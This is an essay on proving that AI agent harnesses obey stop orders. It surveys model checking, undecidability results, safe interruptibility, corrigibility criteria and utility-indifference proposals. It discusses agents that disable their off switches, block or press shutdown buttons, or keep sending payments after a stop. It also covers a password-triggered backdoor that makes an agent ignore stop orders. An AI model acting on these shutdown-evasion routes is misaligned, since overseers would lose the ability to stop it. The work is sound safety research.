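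Partial-order reduction skips orderings that make no difference to the outcome. Once the harness is in stopping mode, the answers to ten sent calls can arrive in any order with the same result, so the search can follow one order and pass through 11 states instead of 1,024. This works only for steps that don't affect each other, and a stop order affects sending because it forbids further calls. The stop might arrive after any subset of the ten calls has gone out, and each subset leaves different payments made, so the search can't follow just one order of sending. The technique therefore saves many states after a stop order but far fewer before it.

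Symbolic model checking replaces lists of states with formulas. The formula "the mode is stopped, every slot is empty or finished, and no sub-agent is alive" describes 1,024 states with ten slots and 1,048,576 with twenty. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts TLC, which lists states one at a time, with Apalache, which turns the same kind of system description into formulas for an automatic solver. But the running time becomes hard to predict. Some sets of states have no short formula, and a solver can get stuck on a system that looks small.

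Bounded search checks only the states within a set number of steps from the start. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) allows at most 12 operations and uses the search to find failures, not to prove that there are none. In the example, a 12-step search would find the draft's payment failure, which takes four steps, but would miss a fault that appears only when all ten slots are sent at once, which takes 20. A bounded search gives a full proof if no reachable state lies beyond its limit. For the example, that limit is 36 steps. Finishing each of the ten calls takes three, starting each of the five sub-agents takes one, and the stop order takes one.

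Limits on size need similar care. *TraceFix* (2026), which repairs coordination protocols for groups of agents, limits the length of message queues but reports any run that would exceed a limit as a violation, so the engineer finds out if the limit was too low. The number of agents is harder to handle. *Token Coherence* (2026) checks a scheme for keeping agents' copies of a shared document consistent, searching about 2,400 states for three agents and one document. The paper's author believes the result also holds for ten agents but won't claim so without checking.

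Abstraction deliberately leaves out detail to reduce the number of states. Suppose the description of the harness keeps only the mode and three yes-or-no facts: whether any call is approved, whether any call is sent, and whether any sub-agent is alive. The description then has 24 states, however many slots the harness has. Where the missing detail would decide what happens next, the description allows both outcomes, so it includes every run of the full harness and some extra ones. Stopped mode has no sent calls or live sub-agents in this small description, so it has none in the full harness either.

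The small description isn't enough to prove that the harness ever reaches stopped mode. When a sent call finishes, the remaining facts don't determine whether other sent calls are unfinished, so the description allows an endless run in which calls keep finishing but at least one sent call is always unfinished. The full harness has no such run, so this is a false alarm. To remove it, the engineer or the tool refines the abstraction by adding back the number of sent calls, then searches again. Sometimes this takes many rounds, and in bad cases it brings back most of the detail.

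Proving each component separately avoids multiplying their states. Two harnesses have about 10¹⁶ joint states, but checking them separately means searching only 200 million combinations. Each check has to make an assumption about the other component, such as that it answers within 30 seconds, and somebody has to find and prove that assumption. Circular assumptions are a danger, because two agents that each wait for the other to stop first can both behave as specified and never stop. Dantas and colleagues list this method and abstraction refinement as directions for further research on agents.

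### What researchers have checked so far

A few researchers have included the trained model itself in the search. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, tested five small open models in three simple simulated tasks: driving a taxi, crossing a frozen lake and trading shares. Their tool turns each state into a prompt, asks the model for an action, and adds only the states that action can lead to, so it leaves out states that the model's choices never reach. The tool uses only the model's outputs, so the amount of computation doesn't depend directly on the network's internal structure, unlike in methods that analyse the network itself. A probabilistic model checker then computes the exact chance of failure.

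The searches that finished covered between 4 and 691 states. The largest, in which a Llama model traded shares, took 678 seconds and gave a 15% probability of bankruptcy. The method queries the model at every reachable state, and these queries took up most of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, needed more than four hours for 17 states of the frozen lake, while the other models needed at most 14 seconds. On the share-trading task, DeepSeek-R1 hit the five-hour limit.

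These numbers are small because the agent is memoryless. Each prompt contains only the current state, and a fixed random seed makes the model's answer repeatable, so one query per state is enough. An agent that remembers its history needs a query for every different history. If each step can turn out in two ways, thirty steps produce 2³⁰ histories, or about a billion. At one query per second, roughly the speed of the Llama run, querying them all would take 34 years.

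Gross and colleagues checked whether the taxi runs out of fuel, the traveller falls into the water or the trader goes bankrupt. None of these is a stop property. Their method could check one if the state and the prompt included a stop order. This would show whether the model obeys the order, but a good harness shouldn't have to rely on the model's obedience.

Most other work checks only the software or protocol around the trained model, which requires no model queries. *Agentproof* (2026) extracts workflow graphs from four agent frameworks and checks them for dead ends, unreachable exits and missing human reviews. It handles graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Each node is a stage of the work, not a full state with memory and pending calls, so this speed is little guide to how fast anyone could search the states of a running agent.

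| Work | What it checked | Size of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | Probability of a failure in a simulated task | 4 to 691 states |
| *Agentproof* | Dead ends, unreachable exits and missing human reviews | Up to 5,000 graph nodes |
| *Token Coherence* | No two agents modify the same document at once | About 2,400 states |
| *Pramana* | Five safety rules for handling claims | 38,563 states in three models |
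| Khan, on SoundGate | No release of an effect after cancellation or rejection, and no double release | 74,805,201 states |

Dantas and colleagues put the reported limit for checking a single agent's plan at 5 to 30 actions. They conclude that verification before execution can't be applied to agents that plan as they go. This is true of the plans, which can't be checked before they exist, but it doesn't follow for stopping. A rule such as "send nothing unless the mode is running" works the same way for every plan, and researchers can verify it by searching the harness, without knowing what the agent will decide to do.

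Khan's SoundGate search checked that the gate never releases an effect after the run is cancelled. It explored every order of submitting, approving, rejecting and cancelling effects within its size limits and found no violation. Of the five obligations, this stop property is the core of response, provided that every effect passes through the gate. The search doesn't establish safe rest, because Khan deliberately left out whether pending decisions are ever made, and the gate can't undo an effect it has already released.

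*TraceFix* checks a property close to safe rest, which is that agents hold no locks and leave no messages waiting when they finish their work. It does not cover agents that stop because someone orders them to.

*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) examines what happens when a run continues after an interruption. Its description of a correct system has 59 reachable states, or 7.4 million with larger limits. A search of these states confirmed, among other things, that no completed effect happens twice. In tests on real frameworks, several processes resumed the same interrupted run at once, and in 36 of 40 test configurations every process carried out an effect that a person had approved only once. Khan's main description covers repeated effects but not the separate rule that only one process may use an approval, so checking more of its states would not have tested that rule.

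## Does undecidability rule such a proof out?

State-space explosion is a practical limit that faster computers and better abstractions can push back. Some researchers argue that proofs about AI also face a limit in principle, because many questions about programs are undecidable. The best known is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. "Halting" here means that the program finishes by itself, not that it obeys a stop order.

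Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts or runs forever. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "it halts" and halting if the answer is "it runs forever". The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist.

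### From halting to stop orders

The result carries over to stop orders. Take the repaired harness, which sends calls only in running mode, and any program P. Then build a new agent as follows:

1. Alongside its normal work, the agent runs P one step at a time in its own memory, where P can't affect anything outside.
2. Until P finishes, the harness follows the repaired rules.
3. Once P has finished, the harness ignores the mode and sends approved calls even after a stop order.

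If P halts, the harness can approve a payment after P finishes, the operator can then order a stop, and the harness will still send the payment. If P never halts, the third rule never applies and the agent sends nothing after a stop order. The agent can therefore send a call after a stop order exactly when P halts. A program that could tell whether any given agent can do this would also solve the halting problem, so no such program exists.

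In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use the same construction for harm in general. Their program runs an arbitrary computation in isolation and then executes a routine that harms people, so it does harm exactly when the computation halts. So no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm anyone. They define containment as a control that blocks a program when it would do harm and allows it otherwise. They conclude that containment is impossible because such a control would have to decide this question. To apply the result to a superintelligence, they assume that the machine can simulate any program and that its input, the state of the world, is arbitrarily complex.

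Under that definition, a control must do much more than a stop button. It must predict harm before the program acts, and it must never block a harmless program. An operator who orders a stop has already decided that the agent should stop, so the harness doesn't have to predict anything, and it may block harmless calls along with harmful ones.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) deals more directly with stopping an agent. A corrigible agent accepts correction. Nayebi's definition requires, among other things, that the agent shut down when asked, leave the off switch alone, and create only sub-agents that do the same. Proposition 4 shows that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the probability of a violation is above zero. The proof uses an agent that takes one forbidden action if P halts and otherwise does nothing. Nayebi considers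 an agent that an attacker has rewritten, so the verifier can't assume that its code follows any particular design.

### Why a better search doesn't help

Kang and Kim explain the difficulty by the logical form of the two claims. Write *Viol*(*P*, *x*, *s*) for "program *P*, run on input *x* for *s* steps, has produced a violation". Anyone can check this for particular values by running the program for *s* steps. The two claims about *P* are then:

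- *P* is unsafe: ∃*x* ∃*s* *Viol*(*P*, *x*, *s*)
- *P* is safe: ∀*x* ∀*s* ¬*Viol*(*P*, *x*, *s*)

Logicians call "there exists" statements Σ₁ and "for all" statements Π₁. As with any safety property, one run can show that a program is unsafe, but no list of successful tests can show that it is safe if it has infinitely many possible runs.

A search that tries all inputs and all numbers of steps would eventually find a violation in every unsafe program. But on a safe program it would run forever, and the searcher would never know whether to keep waiting. In practice, testers set a limit on the search and report "no violation found" when they reach it.

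Kang and Kim prove that even a highly capable AI can't, in general, make a search's report of no violations trustworthy. Their result covers any computable way of proposing inputs to try, including a model trained on every known exploit, together with any computable budget. Any violation the search reports is real, because the search has checked it. But for each such search, there are infinitely many unsafe programs for which it reports no violation.

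The search must miss violations in infinitely many unsafe programs. If it missed them in only finitely many, someone could list those programs in a table and check the table before relying on the search. Together, the table and the search would classify every program correctly, which is impossible because the problem is undecidable.

A better search still finds more violations with the same amount of computation. The theorem also doesn't establish how common the missed programs are or whether a particular harness is one of them. Searching for a proof of safety differs from searching for a violation because a proof is a finite object that a program can check, so if a better search finds one, that settles whether the harness is safe.

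Nayebi extends the impossibility result to verifiers that have an oracle, an imaginary device that answers some undecidable question on request. With an oracle for the halting problem, a verifier could classify every ordinary agent. In Corollary 1, the agents have the oracle too, and the same construction still works, because no program with the oracle can solve the halting problem for all programs with the oracle. Nayebi concludes that no current scheme for scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI on work that people can't check unaided, such as debates between AIs) can certify safety over unlimited time.

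The corollary shows that no such scheme can classify every agent correctly, but it does not settle whether a scheme could certify a particular agent. The corollary also mistakenly places the set of agents that can misbehave among the "for all" statements, while the argument in the appendix applies to the set of agents that never misbehave. This mistake does not affect the undecidability result.

### One program or every program

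Undecidability implies that no procedure is right about every program, but not that a particular program has no proof. Kang and Kim make the same point and compare it to mathematics, where mathematicians prove theorems all the time even though no algorithm can decide which statements have proofs. The induction proof for the repaired harness is about one program, and it checks each rule once. The halting problem doesn't prevent this proof, because nothing in the harness depends on whether some arbitrary computation finishes.

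The busy beaver problem shows how far proofs about particular programs can go. The problem is to find which very small program writes the most symbols before halting. It is undecidable in general, and Alfonseca and colleagues suggest that predicting whether a superintelligence will do harm is harder still. When they wrote in 2016, about 40 five-state programs remained unsettled. Experts believed these would run forever but could not prove it. In 2024, volunteers in the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state program with a proof that the proof assistant Coq checked, confirming that the 1989 champion, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, is the best possible.

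Some safe programs have no proof of safety. Suppose that a program P searches for a contradiction in the verifier's mathematical theory, and that the agent ignores stop orders once P finds one. If the theory is consistent, P never finds a contradiction and the agent is safe. But to prove this, the theory would have to prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent theory of ordinary arithmetic can't do that. An engineer can avoid this problem by not making the stop depend on such a search. Kang and Kim advise designing a system that contains an agent so that its safety can be proved before deployment, rather than building it first and verifying it later.

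*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave in ways nobody can predict. Even if that is right, it doesn't rule out a proof that the stop works, because a proof about the harness doesn't depend on predicting what the model will request.

### Finite memory

Turing's theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps without new input, it must have returned to an earlier state and will loop forever, so waiting that long is enough to decide whether it halts. Searching all reachable states can likewise decide whether a harness with finite memory ever breaks the stop, even if the harness receives outside input.

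Finite memory removes the obstacle in principle, but state-space explosion remains a problem because every extra bit of memory can double the number of states. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that real computers are finite and suggest that engineers aim for a limit such as 2⁸⁰ instead of 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Even 2⁸⁰ states are too many to search one by one, since this would take about 38,000 years at a trillion states per second.

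A large finite system is about as hard to test completely as an infinite one. An inductive proof avoids this problem in both cases because it doesn't check the states one by one.

### Restricting the programs

A verifier can be useful without classifying every program correctly. Suppose it accepts a harness only if every instruction that sends a call comes directly after a check for running mode, with a lock around the two. This condition concerns only how the code is written, so a program can test it by reading the code. The verifier would reject the agent built from P without having to determine whether P halts, because the agent's third rule sends calls without a mode check.

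The drawback is that the verifier rejects some safe programs. If P never halts, the agent built from P never breaks the stop, but the verifier still rejects it. The programmer then has to rewrite the harness in a form the verifier accepts. Compilers similarly reject a program whose data types don't match, even if the faulty line would never run.

Melo and colleagues describe a more general version. They start with a finite set of components that have a desired property and a set of ways to combine them that preserve it. Engineers can build infinitely many systems from these, each with a proof that it has the property. In another of their designs, a judge checks the model's output and replaces anything it rejects with a harmless default. For a stop, the judge only has to check whether the mode is running, and the default is to send nothing.

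But a judge that checks outputs one at a time may miss harm that arises from a sequence of them. In the money transfer, it would approve the debit in running mode and then block the credit after the stop order. Melo and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that their guarantee for a single output no longer covers the whole system once the model runs in a loop.

Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted programs as a way to contain superintelligence, because a machine able to help with problems such as epidemics and climate change would need a general programming language and information about the whole world. Nayebi also thinks people are unlikely to restrict their agents. Both objections concern the agent as a whole. If the restrictions apply only to the harness, the model can be as general as its developers like, but every route from the model to the outside world has to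 pass through the harness. That is harder to ensure when the agent has a shell, since any program it starts may open another route.

### Limiting the number of steps

Melo and colleagues mainly propose making every AI system halt. A neural network does a fixed amount of computation each time it runs, so a single run always finishes. A language model produces text by running the network repeatedly until it generates an end-of-text marker. It may never generate one, so developers also set a maximum length. An agent's harness adds another loop, which may also never end. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a fixed number of steps, and no input could take it out of that state.

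The halting construction fails under a limit like this, because the agent can run P for only a limited number of steps and whether P would have halted later no longer matters. Kang and Kim's proof assumes the opposite, that a program can carry out a computation of any length before it misbehaves. If the inputs are also limited in size, someone could in principle decide whether the agent ever breaks the stop by trying every case.

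The title of the 2025 journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, is accurate about undecidability. But Melo and colleagues caution that guaranteeing that a system halts doesn't make it aligned (doing what its designers intend). The guarantee only makes it decidable whether the system is aligned, and there may still be far too many cases to check.

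A harness that always halts on schedule may also fail to stop when ordered. Suppose a harness ends after 500 rounds of one minute each but ignores stop orders. If the operator orders a stop in round 10, the agent can go on making payments for another eight hours. The harness may then end between a debit and its matching credit. Any nightly job the agent has set up in the cloud will keep running, and a supervisor program may restart the harness with its round counter reset to zero. So a harness can always halt and still fail on response, safe rest, reach and permanence. It fails on access too if the agent can change the counter.

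Conversely, the example harness has no step limit and may run forever if nobody interrupts it, but it stops whenever it receives a stop order. A step limit is still a useful backstop because, like expiring credentials, it ends the run even if the stop order never reaches the harness.

### Checking a finite horizon

Nayebi proposes checking only the first *H* steps of a run. In Proposition 5, an agent in its environment counts as safe if the probability of a violation within *H* steps is exactly zero. Nayebi claims that a randomised algorithm can decide this efficiently for any agent, with a small chance of error. The algorithm simulates the agent many times and scores each run 1 if it contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't. It adds random noise to the scores to protect private data, takes the average, and answers "safe" if the average is below 1/4.

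The proof has a gap. An agent that breaks the rules with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is unsafe by this definition, but a tester would need about 10³⁰ runs on average to see a violation. At a billion runs per second, that would take 40 trillion years. With any feasible number of runs, the average will almost certainly stay near zero and the algorithm will return "safe". Because its threshold is 1/4, it will also usually return "safe" for an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten.

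The error bound is also too loose. It guarantees only that the average is within 1/2 of the true probability, so a perfectly safe agent could score above 1/4 and fail. About four times as many runs would fix this but would not solve the problem of rare violations.

A better algorithm is unlikely to make Proposition 5 true. Suppose an agent sets each of the 100 true-or-false variables in a logical formula by flipping a coin, and disables its off switch if the formula comes out true. If exactly one of the 2¹⁰⁰ settings makes the formula true, the probability of a violation is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. To decide whether the probability is exactly zero, the algorithm would have to determine whether any setting makes the formula true, which is the satisfiability problem. Proposition 5, as stated, implies that an efficient algorithm can solve this problem in every case, but most computer scientists believe that none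 can, even with randomness.

The missing assumption is that the probability of a violation is either zero or at least some known threshold τ that isn't too small. If the probability is at least τ, the chance that *N* independent runs all miss the violation is at most (1 − τ)ᴺ. Without noise, bringing that chance below one in a million takes 1,375 runs for a threshold of 1% and about 13.8 million for a threshold of one in a million. The noise added for privacy increases these numbers considerably, because they then grow with 1/τ² instead of 1/τ.

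Nayebi doesn't state this assumption. The February 2026 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* still defines safety as a probability of exactly zero and refers readers to the extended version for the proof.

A designer could guarantee a threshold by limiting randomness. If the agent and its environment together flip at most *r* fair coins in *H* steps, the probability of a violation is either zero or at least 2⁻ʳ. With ten coins, that minimum is about 0.1%, which is easy to test for. With 100 coins, it is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is too small to test for, and a language model that samples thousands of tokens may use far more randomness than that.

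The alternative is to claim only that violations are rare. That claim is reasonable for accidents but weak for attacks. Suppose an attacker has changed the agent so that it ignores stop orders after reading a certain 100-bit password. In tests with random inputs, the password comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but the attacker can supply it every time.

A correct check of the first *H* steps does not cover later steps, and an agent could count to *H* and then disable its off switch. A step limit prevents this if the harness ends every run by step *H* and nothing restarts it. The inductive proof for the example harness does not need a threshold or a horizon.

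## What do the theorems about interruptible agents prove?

The proofs discussed so far concern the harness and assume that the model may request anything. An older group of theorems concerns the agent's own choices, such as whether a learner comes to avoid interruptions and whether an agent that maximises some quantity will let people switch it off. Most of these theorems assume that the stop works, which a proof about a harness must show. They are mainly relevant to access, because they concern the agent's motive to interfere with the stop.

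The theorems share a setting from reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes something, chooses an action using a rule called its policy, and receives a reward. It tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, with a reward *k* steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent with γ close to 1 gives distant rewards almost as much weight as immediate ones.

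### An override built into the agent

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. A function *I*(*h*) indicates whether the history *h* calls for an interruption. It might be 1 when an operator has sent a signal or a robot is about to drive off a cliff. A second policy, π^INT, determines what an interrupted agent does, such as ceasing to move. The interruption operator combines this with the agent's own policy π:

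INT(π)(*a* | *h*) = θₜ*I*(*h*) π^INT(*a* | *h*) + (1 − θₜ*I*(*h*)) π(*a* | *h*)

When *I*(*h*) is 1, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θₜ and otherwise carries on as before. Orseau and Armstrong stress that θₜ is the chance that the agent is interrupted once somebody has pressed the button, not the chance that somebody presses it. θₜ is part of the agent. The agent's response to the button is therefore an assumption built into the interruption operator rather than something proved, and the assumption is only partial because θₜ starts below 1.

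The interruption probability θₜ starts below 1 and rises slowly because an agent that is always interrupted in some situation may never learn what it should do there. One permitted schedule is θₜ = 1 − *c*/log *t*, where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1, the agent still ignores 7% of interruption signals at step one million and 3.6% at step one trillion. The agent draws independently at each step, so at step one million it would ignore a two-step signal both times in only about 0.5% of cases. A smaller *c* makes the stop more reliable but slows exploration. Anyone building a real stop button would set θₜ to 1 from the start and give up the guarantee about learning.

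That guarantee is the subject of the paper. A learner is safely interruptible if, for every *I* and every interruption policy, there is a schedule with θₜ tending to 1 under which the learner's own policy becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. However many times it has been interrupted, it should act as if it will never be interrupted again.

### Why Q-learning qualifies and Sarsa does not

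Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example, with γ set to 0.5, to show what can go wrong. The agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying in the first state, or 1 per step by moving back and forth between the two. Interruptions happen only in the second state, where they force an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 in total and staying is worth 1.8. If at least half the visits to the second state end in an interruption, moving is worth less than 1.75. An agent that treats interruptions as part of the task will therefore stay in the first state, where it won't be interrupted again.

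Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table *Q*(*s*, *a*) of estimates, one for each action *a* in each state *s*. After earning reward *r* and arriving in state *s*′, the agent moves the estimate for its last action towards a target:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), taken over all actions *a*′
- Sarsa: *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes next

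Suppose both tables in the example already hold the right values for a world without interruptions. In the second state, the best action has a value of 2 and the forced action has a value of 1. Q-learning's target for moving there is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, whether or not an interruption follows. Sarsa's target is 2 without an interruption and 1.5 with one, so it averages 1.75 if half the visits are interrupted. The target for staying is 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, which is higher than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay.

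Safe Sarsa fixes this with a small change, drawing *a*′ from the agent's own policy even if the override then forces a different action. The forced action no longer enters the estimates, and the modified algorithm passes the same test as Q-learning.

Both positive theorems assume a finite number of states, bounded rewards, suitable learning rates, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. They also assume that every state can be reached from every other, so nothing the agent does is irreversible. This assumption fails if the agent can delete the only copy of a file. If the agent can cut the wire to the stop button, the theorems assume that it keeps trying that action forever. The conclusion holds only in the limit, so it doesn't establish how strongly an agent avoids interruptions after a given amount of training.

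Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any computable, deterministic environment. The agent's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero over time. No computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent learner must resist interruption. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of keeping a table of values, can be made safely interruptible. Developers commonly use descendants of these methods to train language models.

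"Safely Interruptible Agents" also leaves open the case of an agent that knows it will be interrupted at 2 a.m. and should arrange its work so that the interruption does little damage. Planning of this kind would help an agent stop safely, but the paper says it may need a completely different solution.

### When one agent learns from another's interruptions

The result for a single learner doesn't carry over to several learners. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he is afraid of a collision, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Adam can then no longer use his brake when he needs it, even though he still has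 full control of his own car and nobody has ever interrupted Bob's.

With several learners there may be no single best policy to converge to, so El Mhamdi and colleagues use a different definition. It requires that agents can still explore everything as θₜ tends to 1, and that each update depends only on the current estimates, the state and the action, not on θₜ. They prove that agents can meet this definition when each one sees what all the others did. If each agent sees only its own actions, Q-learning fails to meet it even in games with a single state, because interruptions of the other agents affect what each agent learns. A signal that announces interruptions fixes this by letting agents leave the affected experiences out of their training data.

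Even under the stronger definition, interruptions can bias agents towards some states. If the learning process has several possible end points, interruptions may also influence which one it reaches.

El Mhamdi and colleagues wrote in 2017 that installing a kill switch is "no technical challenge" and that the hard part is what the agent learns. Khan tested six agent frameworks and found that all of them let some calls take effect after cancellation, which suggests that installing a kill switch is harder than it looked in 2017.

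### Criteria for an agent that accepts shutdown

Safe interruptibility concerns learning from past interruptions. An agent that plans ahead could resist its first shutdown without ever having experienced one. Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky addressed this case in *Corrigibility* (2015), where they set out five criteria:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
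2. It doesn't stop people from pressing the button.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or cause others to press it.
4. Any sub-agents or successors it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The first criterion corresponds to response, the second to access and the fourth to part of reach. No criterion covers the last two of the five obligations, safe rest and permanence. An agent that shuts down between a debit and its matching credit meets all five criteria, and so does one that a supervisor program restarts a second later.

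Armstrong's indifference method tries to meet the second and third criteria by compensating the agent for being stopped. Let *U*_N be its normal utility (the quantity it maximises) and *U*_S its utility after a shutdown. If someone presses the button, the agent receives *U*_S plus a correction that depends on its earlier action *a*:

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*_N | no press, *a*] − E[*U*_S | press, *a*]

With this correction, the agent expects E[*U*_N | no press, *a*] whether or not anyone presses the button. The probability of a press doesn't affect this value, so the agent gains nothing by changing that probability.

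Suppose that finishing a task is worth 10, being stopped is worth 0, blocking the button subtracts 1, and the chance of a stop is 50%. Without the correction, the agent expects 5 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it blocks it. With the correction, it expects 10 and 9, so it leaves the button alone. But it wouldn't repair a broken button, because the repair would also subtract 1 and bring it nothing. For the same reason, it would build sub-agents without a button if doing so raised its expected value slightly. The method removes the motive to block the button but gives the agent no motive to keep it working or to give sub-agents one.

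*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) constructs agents that satisfy all five criteria and a sixth that the paper adds. It also describes an agent that provably satisfies them but is still less corrigible than its designers would want. The criteria are therefore incomplete, and a proof that an agent meets them does not show that it is as corrigible as its designers want.

### Preferences about the button

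The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks which preferences would make an agent leave its shutdown button alone and still be useful. His theorems show that agents satisfying some conditions that seem harmless will often try to prevent or cause a shutdown, even when that means giving up something else they value.

In a simplified version of the argument, the agent can rank any two outcomes. If it prefers running to being stopped, it has a reason to block the button, and if it prefers being stopped, it has a reason to press it. It has no reason to do either only if it is exactly indifferent, and a small change in reward can end that indifference. For example, an agent that is indifferent between being stopped with 5 units of reward and running on with 10 will prefer running on with 11 to being stopped with 5, which gives it a reason to block the button.

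This problem is worse for agents that give more weight to future reward. An agent that earns 1 per step for as long as it runs loses 1/(1 − γ) in discounted reward if it is shut down immediately, which is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The second agent would sacrifice up to fifty times as much reward to keep running.

Thornley's proposed solution drops the assumption that the agent can rank any two outcomes. The agent would have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It would have no preference between a short run and a long one, and a small bonus added to either wouldn't create a preference, as it would if the agent were indifferent. The agent also needs a rule for uncertain choices. If blocking the button would leave it slightly worse off for every length of run, the agent should not block it, however much blocking would raise the chance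 of a long run.

This proposal handles the motive to give something up for a longer run, but an agent with gaps in its preferences might accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off than when it began. It could avoid this by filling the gaps, but then the theorems would apply to it again. A defender can answer that the agent could instead refuse any option worse than one it has already turned down, which protects it without giving it a preference about shutdown. Like the indifference method, the proposal also achieves only part of corrigibility. It leaves the agent with no reason to touch the button, but it doesn't make the agent report a broken button or ensure that its sub-agents have a button too.

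### When shutdown leaves people no worse off

An agent can obey every order and still do harm if its supervisor gives the wrong ones. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, in *Human control: Definitions and algorithms* (2023), identify three conditions that together guarantee a benefit to the human:

- Obedience: if the human orders a shutdown, the agent shuts down.
- Vigilance: the human orders a shutdown whenever continuing has a lower expected value than stopping.
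- Caution: shutting down immediately has an expected value of at least zero.

They call the combination of obedience, caution and vigilance shutdown instructability. Obedience is the same condition as response, and caution is a weak form of safe rest. In the version Nayebi uses, caution covers only a shutdown in the starting state, averaged over possible starting states. It therefore leaves out the half-finished transfer, which arises only after the agent has begun to work. The theorem assumes all three conditions, so someone still has to show that they hold for a real agent. Vigilance would be the hardest to show, since it requires a person to judge every proposed action correctly on the information available.

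If the supervisor is not vigilant, a corrigible agent may not benefit the human. Suppose an action is worth −2 to the human, a shutdown is worth −1, and the supervisor approves everything. A fully corrigible agent asks permission, receives it and causes the worse outcome. Conversely, an agent that disables its switch and does something useful is beneficial without being corrigible. Nayebi concludes that neither corrigibility nor benefit to the human implies the other.

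### Five ranked utilities

Nayebi's results on undecidable safety questions concern agents that an attacker has rewritten. Nayebi also proves positive theorems about agents that keep their original goals. The basic setting is a one-round game in which the agent sees part of the situation and sends the human a message. The agent then disables the off switch and acts, proposes an action and waits, or shuts itself off. If it waits, the human approves the action or turns the agent off.

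The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities:

1. Deference is +1 for waiting and −1 for either of the other moves.
2. Switch access is 0 if the switch remains as likely to work as if the agent had done nothing, and as low as −1 otherwise.
3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything in the message is true and −1 if not.
4. Low impact is 0 if a set of auxiliary goals remains as achievable as before, and as low as −1 otherwise.
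5. The task reward lies between −*B* and *B*.

Theorem 1 requires each weight to be sufficiently larger than the ones below it. If *B* is 1 and any impact incurs the full penalty of −1, then weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough. An agent that waits scores lowest if it lies, has a high impact and fails at its task, which gives 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. An agent that acts without permission scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so waiting is better whatever the task offers. Similar comparisons show that the best policy always tells the truth and has no avoidable impact, and only then pursues the task.

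The second weight only has to lie between the first and the third, by any margin. Waiting can't damage the switch in this game, so an agent that always waits preserves access without a separate utility for it. Response and permanence come from the rules, because a working switch turns the agent off when the human answers "off", and the agent then stays off.

In this game, the supervisor can order a stop only when the agent asks for permission, so the supervisor can't interrupt an action already under way. An agent that makes thousands of tool calls would also have to ask thousands of times. The theorem shows that a designer can give an agent a motive to ask by making it the best policy, but the rules of the game already assume most of what a harness has to guarantee.

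Theorem 2 allows for errors in learning the utilities and in choosing actions, which it combines into one number, ε. In the example, the three gaps between the weights, or margins, are 1, 3 and 1, so the chance that the agent acts without permission, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most ε(1/1 + 1/3 + 1/1) ≈ 2.33ε. To guarantee that this chance is below 1%, ε must be below about 0.0043, on a scale where the agent's total utility runs from −20 to 12.

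### What happens over several rounds

Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to *T* rounds, but only for an agent with almost no interest in the future. Let *B*max be the sum of the first four weights plus *B* times the fifth. The total for one round always lies between −*B*max and *B*max. Each margin must exceed

ε₀ = 2*B*maxγ/(1 − γ),

which limits how much a change in the current round can affect all later ones.

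The third margin alone requires γ < 1/9. This margin is smaller than the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of *B*max because *B*max also includes three larger weights. The three margins together give a tighter limit. The fourth weight must exceed ε₀, so the second and third, which are larger, must too. The first margin is less than twice the first weight minus the sum of the fourth weight and twice the third, so the first weight must exceed 2ε₀. *B*max is therefore more than 5ε₀, and substituting the definition of ε₀ gives γ < 1/11.

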